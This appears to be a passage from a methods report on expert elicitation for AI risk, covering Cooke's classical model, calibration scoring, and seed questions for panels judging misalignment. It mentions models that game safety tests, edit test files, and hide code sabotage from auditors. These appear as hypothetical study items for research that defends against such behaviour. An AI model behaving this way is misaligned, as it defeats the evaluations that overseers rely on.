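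The pilot was also much more rushed than the guide recommends. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes per task, only five of them for discussion. The experts gave single numbers instead of ranges, so the study doesn't show how unsure each of them was. They also had to guess at details the question left out, such as how strong the target's defences were and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt pushed to raise their estimates for each new task because the tasks kept getting harder.

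The next study fixed several of these problems but required far more work from its experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. A human panel worked on one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

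Each expert estimated this scenario's ten uncertain factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates in total. For each estimate, they gave a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, a confidence level and written reasons. The experts first worked alone, then discussed the results in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months of the experts' time, which is why they used simulated panels for the other scenarios (covered in a later section).

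The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may just be because probabilities can't exceed 100%, whereas quantities have no upper limit. In the resulting distribution of total damage, the mean lay above the middle half of the outcomes, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the mean.

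The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people might when they know that well-informed colleagues disagree with them. For individual experts, the correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some dissenters were therefore about as sure of themselves as people near the average. These correlations don't show who was right, and Murray and colleagues note that the whole panel could be far from the truth. Some answers also suggested fatigue or inattention. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

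The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will let experts pinpoint where they disagree. The pilot had already shown that experts mainly disagreed about whether solving puzzles predicts success in real attacks.

### What carries over to misalignment

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the general method behind the December models. The method is meant to apply to loss of control over AI as well as to cybercrime, but so far it has been tested mainly on cybercrime, which is an easier subject in several ways.

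Cybercriminals attacked companies before they had AI, so analysts can estimate a baseline success rate from past attacks, and the experts only have to judge how much AI changes it. In the pilot, every expert started from a baseline of 25%, and on the easiest task all seven published second-round estimates were between 25.5% and 30%. Without a starting number, the experts might have disagreed much more. No comparable number exists for misalignment, and if a facilitator supplied one, the panel's agreement would partly reflect the facilitator's choice.

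The cybercrime experts also estimated rates. Many groups attack many companies, so "a 35% chance of success" describes repeated events, and a range around it makes sense. A developer's main question about misalignment, however, concerns a single model.

Benchmark scores are also easier to interpret as evidence of a model's ability than safety tests are as evidence of its aims. A model can't solve a problem that is beyond it, so a correct solution is solid evidence of some skill. But a better score on a safety test may only mean that the model is better at recognising tests.

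IDEA's rules on evidence also need to change. Experts can look up whatever they like in the Investigate step, but a prior requires the evidence cut-off discussed earlier. For misalignment, the facilitator should therefore give every panelist the same file of evidence before the first estimate and ask them not to look beyond it. Panelists are then more likely to anchor on the file, but without the cut-off nobody could update their priors correctly.

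The design transfers best to likelihoods. An analyst could replace the benchmark tasks with the results of blind audits, and ask how many of 100 naturally misaligned models an audit would catch if it had caught 20, 50 or 80 of 100 deliberately misaligned ones. This is a rate, so the four-step format applies, and the panel would start from a measured number, as the cybercrime experts did. The answers would still depend on how closely the deliberately misaligned models resemble natural ones, and two groups of experts could easily disagree about this, as they did about the hacking puzzles.

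## How Cooke's classical model weights experts by tested performance

The IDEA protocol usually weights all experts equally. But some people estimate much better than others, and neither experience nor self-rated expertise reveals who they are. Cooke's classical model tests the experts on seed questions and gives more weight to those who do well.

Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it to study volcanic hazards on the island of Montserrat, food-borne disease, and sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. The name refers to classical statistics, because the analyst treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and tests them against data.

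Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that the experts and facilitators commit beforehand to the rule for combining the answers. They don't have to agree on the answers. This could suit a panel on misalignment, because people whose estimates differ a hundredfold may still agree on what would be a fair test.

### Seed questions and quantiles

Each expert answers every seed question and every target question with three numbers, her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Suppose a target question is what percentage of naturally misaligned models an audit would catch. An expert who answers 20%, 45% and 70% thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 20%, an even chance that it is below 45%, and a 5% chance that it is above 70%. Her three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and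 5%.

The experts answer separately, traditionally in an interview with the facilitator. They shouldn't know the answers to the seed questions, but they should know enough to give a sensible range. The best seeds are predictions in the experts' own field that the analyst can check soon afterwards. (The next section discusses where to find seeds for misalignment.) Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane advise using at least 15 and putting them in exactly the same format as the target questions.

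### Scoring calibration

The analyst counts how many of the true answers fell into each of an expert's four intervals. If she is perfectly calibrated, about 5% of them should fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between that and her median, and so on. Write p for these expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), s for the shares that the analyst actually observes, and n for the number of seeds. The distance between s and p is the relative information:

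I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds zero. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, then defines the expert's *statistical accuracy*, or calibration score, as

C = P(χ² ≥ 2n × I(s, p))

Here χ² is a chi-square random variable with three degrees of freedom. If a perfectly calibrated expert answered many independent seed questions, 2n × I(s, p) would approximately follow the same distribution. C is therefore a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 0 is strong evidence of poor calibration, and higher scores are better.

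Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions:

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | 2n × I(s, p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10.62 | 0.014 |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |

For Expert A, I(s, p) is 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.0444, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Her score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seeds, because the counts must be whole numbers and 5% of ten is half a question. A score of exactly 1 requires at least 20 seeds.

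Expert B is overconfident. Half of the true answers fell outside his 90% ranges, when only about one in ten should have. Expert C's ranges contained every true answer, which is slightly too often, so she scores lower than Expert A.

An expert can get a low statistical accuracy score even when their best guesses are right, because the score doesn't measure how close those guesses are to the truth. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary expert whose median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. The analyst puts a true answer that equals the median into the second interval, so the counts across the four intervals could be 1, 9, 0, 0, which would give a statistical accuracy of about 0.003. This case is very unlikely, but Hanea and Nane give a milder version in which four exact medians lower an expert's score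 from 0.83 to 0.39.

With so few seeds, luck can change an expert's score a lot. If one true answer had fallen just below Expert A's 5% quantile instead of just above it, her counts would have been 2, 3, 4, 1 and her score 0.31. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with ten seeds. They recommend treating scores above about 0.05 as good without reading much into the differences between them. The weighting formula nevertheless gives an expert with a score of 0.83 more than twice the weight of an equally informative expert with a score of 0.39.

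### Scoring information

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide, nearly uninformative ranges, so the analyst also scores how concentrated her probabilities are. This score requires a background range for each question. The analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and, for a seed question, the true answer, then usually extends it by 10% of its width at each end. For a percentage question, the range can be 0 to 100.

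The analyst then compares the expert with someone who considers every value in the range equally likely. If rᵢ is the share of the background range that the expert's interval i covers, her information score for the question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

and her overall score is the average over the seeds. Suppose the range is 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 has intervals that cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, and her information score is 0.55. If she answers 40, 50 and 60, it rises to about 1.15.

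The score depends on where her median falls as well as on the width of her range. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, although his range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because he puts 45% of his probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's information score depends on the other experts' answers, but not on whether the expert was right. One colleague with an extreme answer stretches the background range and raises everyone else's score. When answers differ by more than about four orders of magnitude, as they might for very small probabilities, the analyst usually measures the range on a logarithmic scale.

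### From scores to weights

The combined score is the product of the two scores, unless the expert's statistical accuracy C is below a cut-off α:

w = C × information if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

Each expert's weight is her combined score divided by the panel's total. For the three experts above, with invented information scores:

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Combined score | Weight without a cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
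|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 73% | 75% |
| B | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0.028 | 2.5% | 0% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 24% | 25% |

Expert B is twice as informative as Expert A but gets almost no weight, even without the cut-off. Calibration scores commonly vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information scores vary much less, so calibration mostly determines the product of the two scores. Information matters mainly when comparing experts who are about equally well calibrated.

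The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for each target question. Suppose their quantiles for the percentage of misaligned models the audit would catch are 20, 45 and 70 for Expert A, 70, 80 and 90 for Expert B, and 5, 40 and 90 for Expert C. If the analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly within each interval, equal weighting gives a 41% chance that the audit catches more than 70% of misaligned models. With performance weights and the 0.05 cut-off, the chance falls to 9.5%.

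The effect on a Bayesian calculation is smaller, because only the average catch rate matters for a single audit result. Performance weighting lowers this average from 56% to 45%. With the earlier 10% prior and a 95% pass rate for aligned models, this raises the probability that a passing model is misaligned from 4.9% to 6.0%. A developer would have to decide whether this change justifies testing the experts.

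The cut-off of 0.05 is only an example. In the usual version of the method, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, pools the experts' answers to the seed questions each time, and keeps the cut-off that gives the pool the best combined score. This often leaves very few experts with any weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the optimised pool had the same scores as the best single expert in 12 of 33 studies.

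Cooke insists that the method does not reject experts who get zero weight, because their quantiles still help set the background range and the other experts usually already cover their input. In a study of ice sheets, Hanea and Nane found that removing one zero-weight expert from the panel entirely lowered the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. Clients may still be uneasy if the answer from a panel of ten experts comes from only one or two of them.

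In a common variant, *item weights*, the analyst uses the expert's information score for each question instead of her average over the seed questions. An expert who gives a wide range on a question she knows little about then has less influence on that question, but this works only if experts recognise what they don't know.

### Why the scoring is said to reward honesty

A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert maximizes her expected score only by stating what she really believes. Experts have to be scored on both calibration and information, because calibration alone would let them ignore how informative they were, and information alone would give excellent scores to absurdly narrow ranges even if none of them were right.

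Cooke proves that the combined score with a cut-off is strictly proper in the long run. Suppose an expert exaggerates her certainty by reporting ranges that she privately expects to contain the truth 80% of the time instead of 90%. As the number of seeds grows, the observed shares settle at values different from p, so 2n × I(s, p) grows without limit. Her statistical accuracy score falls toward zero and eventually drops below the cut-off. The narrower ranges improve her information score, but only by a limited amount, which can't offset the loss in accuracy. If she reports her real beliefs, she has no reason to expect her accuracy score to shrink as the seeds accumulate.

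With only ten seeds, however, an expert can expect to gain by exaggerating her confidence a little. Suppose her beliefs follow a normal curve, and she narrows her honest 90% ranges until she expects them to contain the truth 85% of the time. On the chi-square approximation, this lowers her expected accuracy score by about 6% but raises an information score of 1 by about 12%. With 100 seeds, the same exaggeration would lower her expected accuracy score by about 45%, so she would clearly do better to give her honest ranges.

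The proof also applies to frequencies across the whole set of questions, not to each answer. If an expert deliberately sets her median too high on half of the seed questions and too low on the other half, the errors can cancel out in the counts. Few experts would do this, especially without knowing the true answers. But experts on misalignment who want to influence policy have more reason to think strategically than experts on oysters do, and a panel with ten seed questions should not rely on the proof alone to ensure honest answers.

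### How experts score

Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies that clients had commissioned between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects including air traffic control, terrorism, volcanoes and grants for children's health insurance. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions.

Of the 320 experts in these studies, 227 had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. If all of them had been perfectly calibrated, only about 16 should have scored that low. Hanea and Nane report a similar result for studies from before 2006, in which 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, a 2019 working paper by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, extends the newer data to 49 studies, in which 383 of 516 experts scored below 0.05.

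Most panels still included at least one good expert, with the best expert scoring above 0.05 in 26 of the 33 studies. The best expert's score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. If these differences reflect lasting skill, giving the best and worst experts equal weight seems wasteful.

Equal weighting does much better than the experts' individual scores suggest, though. It gave a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies. When overconfident experts give narrow ranges in different places, the average of their distributions is wide, so it usually contains the truth. But the result can be too vague to help with a decision. In many of the studies, equal weighting had less than half the information score of performance weighting.

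### Performance weighting against equal weighting

The simplest comparison is to score both pools on the same seed questions that the analyst used to set the weights. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies; the exception was a study of health insurance in Nebraska. Its score was typically 3.4 times as high, or 3.9 times with item weights. With the older studies included, Hemming and colleagues count 76 of 78 in which performance weighting scored higher.

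Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, but how often it comes first depends on which other methods are compared. Cooke's supplement also includes the average of the experts' quantiles, which had the best combined score in four of the studies, so performance weighting came first in at most 29 in that comparison.

These results also give performance weighting an unfair advantage, because the analyst chose the weights and the cut-off to do well on those seed questions. A fair test would use the true answers to the target questions, but these rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the pools on the rest.

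They used 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the rest to test them. With ten seeds, there are 45 such splits, and they averaged the scores over all of them. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, and its combined score was typically 1.44 times as high. If the methods were equally good, the chance of performance weighting scoring higher in at least 26 studies would be about 0.001.

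Using 80% of the seeds to set the weights affects the result. Performance weighting won only 19 studies when 20% of the seeds set the weights, and 20 when 30% or 40% did, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke reasonably defend the choice of 80% on the grounds that weights from two or three seeds are very unstable and don't resemble the ones a real study would use. But 80% often leaves only two questions for the test, barely enough to show whether a pool is well calibrated.

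In cross-validation, performance weighting had about twice the information score of equal weighting but about 75% of its statistical accuracy, or calibration. In the extended set of 49 studies, performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42, though its average statistical accuracy was again lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54.

The verdict therefore depends on how much one values a narrower answer. The combined score is the product of statistical accuracy and information, so doubling the information makes up for halving the statistical accuracy. An analyst estimating the cost of an invasive fish may accept that trade, but a developer deciding whether to release a model might not if the main danger is a range that excludes the true value.

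### The critics and the replies

Robert Clemen first asked in 2008 whether performance weighting would keep its advantage on questions that were not used to set the weights. As Colson and Cooke recount, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the pool on the question he had removed. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng then applied the same test to more studies and found a significant advantage across 28, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

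Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting, and he illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining data favour the first expert by 4 to 1. The new pool gives tails a probability of only 0.32, and the analyst then tests it on the removed tail. The same happens in reverse when he removes a head. Over ten tosses, the likelihood of the data under the pool falls to about 1% of its value with equal weights.

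The bias is real, although the example exaggerates it by using two experts whose errors cancel exactly. Removing two seeds out of ten should cause some of this bias, so Colson and Cooke's 26 wins may understate the advantage of performance weighting. Cooke also disputes Lin and Cheng's calculations. He could not match 6 of their 28 studies to any in his database, and many of their other scores differed greatly from the published ones.

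Other researchers have split the seeds in other ways. Eggstaff and colleagues went through all possible splits for 62 studies. The table collects the main results, with each win meaning a higher combined score for performance weighting:

| Test | Wins for performance weighting |
|---|---|
| Same seeds for weights and test, 2006–2015 | 32 of 33 studies |
| Clemen, one seed removed at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
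| Cooke, seeds split in half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all splits | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of seeds for weights | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% of seeds for weights | 42 of 49 studies |

The rows are not independent, because many of them use the same studies. Cooke or his collaborators also produced most of the favourable results, and the data come from studies that used his method. The results are consistent enough to suggest a real advantage on seed questions, but they do not suggest that every panel will benefit.

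In the San Diego study of the effectiveness of surgical procedures, for instance, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting on the original seeds. But in cross-validation it scored lower, no matter what share of the seeds was used to set the weights. When that share was 80%, its combined score was only 44% of the score for equal weighting. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst who finds such a reversal might use equal weights for that study.

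They also found that the number of experts and the number of seed questions made no clear difference to how well performance weighting did, but the quality of the best expert did. Where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.05, performance weighting typically scored 1.54 times as high as equal weighting in cross-validation, compared with 1.14 times where it was below. If nobody on a misalignment panel is well calibrated, weighting its members by performance will probably not help much.

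Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, a co-author of the Delphi reviews discussed earlier, questioned differential weighting in two articles in 2015. They state in the title of the second that only experimental evidence will determine how useful it is. The existing record isn't experimental, because analysts chose the seeds and experts, and nobody randomly assigned panels to different methods and compared their answers to the target questions. Cross-validation deals with the reuse of data, but it can't show that people who do well on the seeds also do well on the targets.

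With so few seed questions, the differences between experts could also be luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the experts' answers to each seed question among imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times for each of 49 studies. If real experts differed only by luck, the real panels should score about the same as the scrambled ones. But in 20 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the scrambled panels, a result that luck would be expected to produce in only two or three studies.

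This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across a set of seed questions. An analyst can accept that and still prefer equal weights, because weights from ten questions are imprecise and averaging lets the experts' errors cancel. So the result doesn't refute equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does, on the grounds that equal weighting assumes experts don't differ.

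The apparent gain from performance weighting also depends on the method it is compared with. In the 49 studies, the simple average of the experts' medians was typically about 58% further from the truth than the median of the performance-weighted pool. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights already removes a large part of that error, and the gain from performance weighting over the median of this equal-weight pool is only about 22%.

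The client has to weigh this gain against the work of writing and checking the seeds and of finding an analyst who can run and explain the method. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, the team spent more time agreeing on the best seeds than creating them. Cooke and colleagues reply that writing clear target questions is most of the work anyway and often suggests seeds.

Hemming and colleagues, who are outside Cooke's circle, tested the classical model on the answers from the Great Barrier Reef study described earlier. They converted the ranges to 90% intervals and treated the best guesses as medians. Only 23 of the 58 people had a statistical accuracy above 0.05.

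The largest improvement came from taking an equally weighted average of whole distributions instead of IDEA's usual average of bounds and best guesses, which raised the median combined score across the eight groups from 0.14 to 0.41. Performance weighting with an optimised cut-off gave some further improvement. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help, but that there is "no a-priori guarantee of improvement". They see the main benefit of seed questions as letting the analyst check which pool represents the uncertainty best, even if that is the equally weighted one.

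This is a good reason to use seed questions on a panel about misalignment, however the experts are weighted. If a panel's 90% ranges contain the truth only half of the time, a developer who knows this can treat its estimates with more caution.

### Why one yes-or-no question fits badly

The standard method works for quantities that can take many values, but developers most want to know whether a particular model is misaligned, which has only two possible answers. If we code "aligned" as 0 and "misaligned" as 1, an expert who thinks misalignment has a 10% probability would have to give 0, 0 and 1 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, as would anyone with a probability between 5% and 50%. Anyone below 5% would give 0, 0 and 0, so the method could not distinguish an expert who says 0.1% from one who says 4%.

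Cooke also proposed a version for events. Experts assign each event to a probability level, such as 10% or 20%, and the analyst compares each level with how often the events assigned to it occur. Hanea and Nane report that researchers have rarely applied this version, that the method's standard software doesn't include it, and that it needs many more seed questions.

When experts give quantiles, every question tests the same four probabilities, so an analyst can pool the results from ten very different questions. Yes-or-no questions need a separate set of events for each probability level. Suppose an expert gives 20 events a 5% probability each, and none of them happens. This would occur 36% of the time if the true rate is 5%, and 82% of the time if it is 1%. Even 20 seed questions are therefore weak evidence about whether she can tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk, a distinction that could matter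 a great deal for misalignment.

The analyst could use the Brier score for yes-or-no forecasts, as in the intelligence tournament described earlier. Colson and Cooke object to adding up such scores over separate events. An expert who gives heads a 50% probability on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although her probability was badly wrong in the second case. The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule, but the total alone cannot show whether an expert is calibrated.

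Hanea and Nane warn against mixing questions about quantities with questions about the probability of an event, so weights set with the first kind should not be applied to experts' probabilities that one model is misaligned. They see no reason to think that skill at one kind of task transfers to another, and cite studies in which people who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

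The classical model is more useful for the likelihoods, because experts can give quantiles for the share of misaligned models that an audit would catch. It could also handle the share of training runs that produce a defined disposition, though the analyst should ask about a large number of runs. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert whose median estimate is that one of ten coral reefs will become diseased. The only lower whole number she can give as her 5% quantile is zero, which implies a 5% chance that the number of diseased reefs is negative. Asking about 1,000 training runs leaves more whole numbers below the median.

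Very small rates can cause trouble even on a logarithmic scale. An expert who thinks the disposition is almost impossible may give 0% as her 5% quantile, which the analyst would normally replace with a tiny number such as 0.00000001 so that the calculations work. This substitute can double the length of the background range. The other experts then look more informative, and the differences between their information scores have less effect on their weights. If the panel expects rates this low, the analyst and the experts should agree, before the experts answer any questions, on the smallest value they can meaningfully distinguish from zero.

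## Finding test questions for judges of misalignment

Performance weighting depends on good seed questions. For misalignment, the ideal ones would come from a list of deployed systems whose true aims are known, but no such list exists. Investigators have seldom established that a deployed system has hidden harmful aims, and establishing that a system has none is even harder.

Other fields have a milder version of this problem. Their analysts also rarely learn the answers to their target questions in time, but they can usually test experts on closely related questions. For example, an analyst can't wait a century to check a volcanologist's forecast, but can check her forecast of next month's earthquakes under the same volcano.

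### Why general knowledge is a poor test

The easiest substitute is general knowledge, such as the almanac questions on which the reactor panels practised. *Calibration and Information in Expert Resolution* (Cooke, Mendel and Thijs, 1988) tested this substitute by comparing experienced and inexperienced experts. The two groups did about equally well on questions outside their field, but the experienced experts did much better on questions from it. Scores on the general-knowledge questions did not predict scores in the field.

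Letting the experts weight each other doesn't look promising either. In a few studies in which experts rated their colleagues, the ratings correlated negatively with measured performance.

The 1988 result is also a reason to choose seed questions carefully. If skill at almanac questions doesn't carry over to a person's own subject, people who are good at predicting benchmark scores may not be good at judging a model's aims.

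### Five possible sources of seed questions

| Source | Skill it tests | Wait for the answer | Could experts already know it? | Resemblance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of AI capabilities | Extrapolating progress | Months to years | Not at first, but results may come out mid-survey | Low |
| Unpublished evaluation results | Predicting behaviour in tests | None | The developer's staff could | Medium |
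| New experiments on alignment training | Predicting how training changes dispositions | Weeks to months | Only if someone ran a pilot | Fairly high for priors |
| Verdicts of blind audits | Judging how often audits catch misalignment | Weeks to months | The team that trained the models knows part of it | High for likelihoods, none for priors |
| Incident counts | Predicting failures and whether people report them | About a year | Partly, once the year has begun | Low to medium |

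Test questions about AI capabilities are the easiest to find, because companies publish benchmark scores with every new model. But the answers can change after the analyst has used them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave the best result on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, as 66.3%, and later corrected it to 72.6%.

If the test questions are about unpublished evaluation results, the answers already exist and the analyst can score the panel the same day. A panel about a developer's model is likely to include the developer's staff, who may have seen its results, so the analyst should use another company's results. Published results are less suitable because specialists may remember them. They may also be unrepresentative. If researchers prefer to publish surprising findings, questions drawn from published papers will make any panel look overconfident.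 Both kinds of question only test whether an expert can predict evaluation results. An expert could be excellent at this and have no insight into a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

Questions about the results of new alignment training experiments come closer to testing the beliefs behind an expert's prior. An expert who thinks ordinary training often produces unintended goals should expect different results from one who thinks it rarely does. If the analyst collects forecasts before the experiment starts, nobody can already know the answer. The main weakness is that researchers usually plant the disposition they are trying to remove, and a planted disposition may be easier to remove than one that developed during ordinary training.

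Blind audits are the best source of test questions about likelihoods, because the red team knows which models it trained to misbehave. But they can't test an expert's prior, because the red team also decides how many models to train that way. Guessing that number correctly shows only that the expert can predict the red team's choice, which doesn't tell us whether they know how often training goes wrong.

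Incident counts depend on disclosure as well as behaviour. A company that starts reporting every failure will seem to have become more dangerous, while a model that schemes undetected adds nothing to the count. A question's wording can also decide how it resolves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, so an expert who had foreseen government intervention within weeks would have got no credit for it.

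Some of these disputes don't arise when an official body publishes the figure on a schedule. In the same survey, experts forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. This is a good seed question for a panel on cybercrime, but it has very little to do with whether a model has hidden aims.

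### Three sample questions

The developer of the research assistant in the earlier example could ask its panel the following questions. Each expert would answer with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

1. "In February 2027, another company gave its newest model 1,000 coding tasks, with an instruction not to edit the test files. In what percentage of the tasks did the model edit at least one test file?"
2. "Researchers have trained a model to insert faults into code, which it does in 60% of a fixed set of 500 tasks. Next month they will train ten copies of it on 5,000 examples of honest coding, in a different random order for each copy, and give each copy the 500 tasks again. In what percentage of these 5,000 attempts will the copies insert a fault?"
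3. "A red team has trained 100 models to sabotage code and hide it, and has mixed them with 100 models that had no such training. An AI auditing agent will investigate each model once and label it 'saboteur' or 'benign'. What percentage of the 100 saboteurs will the agent label 'saboteur'?"

The accompanying document would name the models and define what counts as a fault. The third question also needs a matching question about the benign models, because an agent that calls every model a saboteur would catch 100% of the saboteurs.

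To meet Hanea and Nane's minimum of 15 seed questions, a study would need about five of each kind. One audit exercise could supply several, for example questions about different types of sabotage, but the answers would be correlated. If the auditing agent is unusually good, everyone who underestimated it will be wrong on all the questions.

Using fewer seeds makes the scores much less reliable. Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. This expert had a 24% chance of beating a perfectly calibrated colleague on calibration with five seeds, and a 14% chance with ten. Even with more seeds, a single question can greatly change an expert's weight. In one study with 23 seeds, the leading expert had 77% of the weight, but removing one seed changed this to between 41% and 100%, depending on the seed. Whoever chooses the seeds for a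 divided panel can therefore influence its answer, so the experts should approve the list before anyone knows the results.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Some people who judge AI risk already have a forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of the US intelligence tournament described earlier. The 2022 tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion, and it rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

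By the time of the report, 38 of the questions had known answers. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
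| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes weren't independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they had been perfectly correlated, the chances would have been 2.3% and 8.6%. The results therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of roughly 4 to 65, depending on the correlation.

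Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, experts typically expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So an analyst can't correct the panel by assuming that technology always moves faster than people expect.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

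The institute now also runs a monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. For many questions, panelists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so once the questions resolve, an analyst can check whether about half of the answers fall between each person's 25% and 75% quantiles. The experts also disagree enough for scores to distinguish them. Differences between people account for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

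Most of the panel's questions are still open, but some forecasts already look too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the post that the set had only 15 problems, so the error looks smaller as a count: GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts had expected about two in 2026.

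In spring 2026, a survey asked experts and superforecasters to predict METR's "80% time horizon" at the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a result close to these forecasts, 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so people who answered in the last few days could have seen the result. Before using a question like this to test judges, an analyst should discard any answers given after the result was published.

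Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median 2025 forecast in another survey was about right for benchmarks of AI research engineering and advanced mathematics, and fairly close for OSWorld and a benchmark of software repairs. But on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles used in the cybercrime pilot, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had apparently based their forecasts on how hard the puzzles seemed instead of extending the trend.

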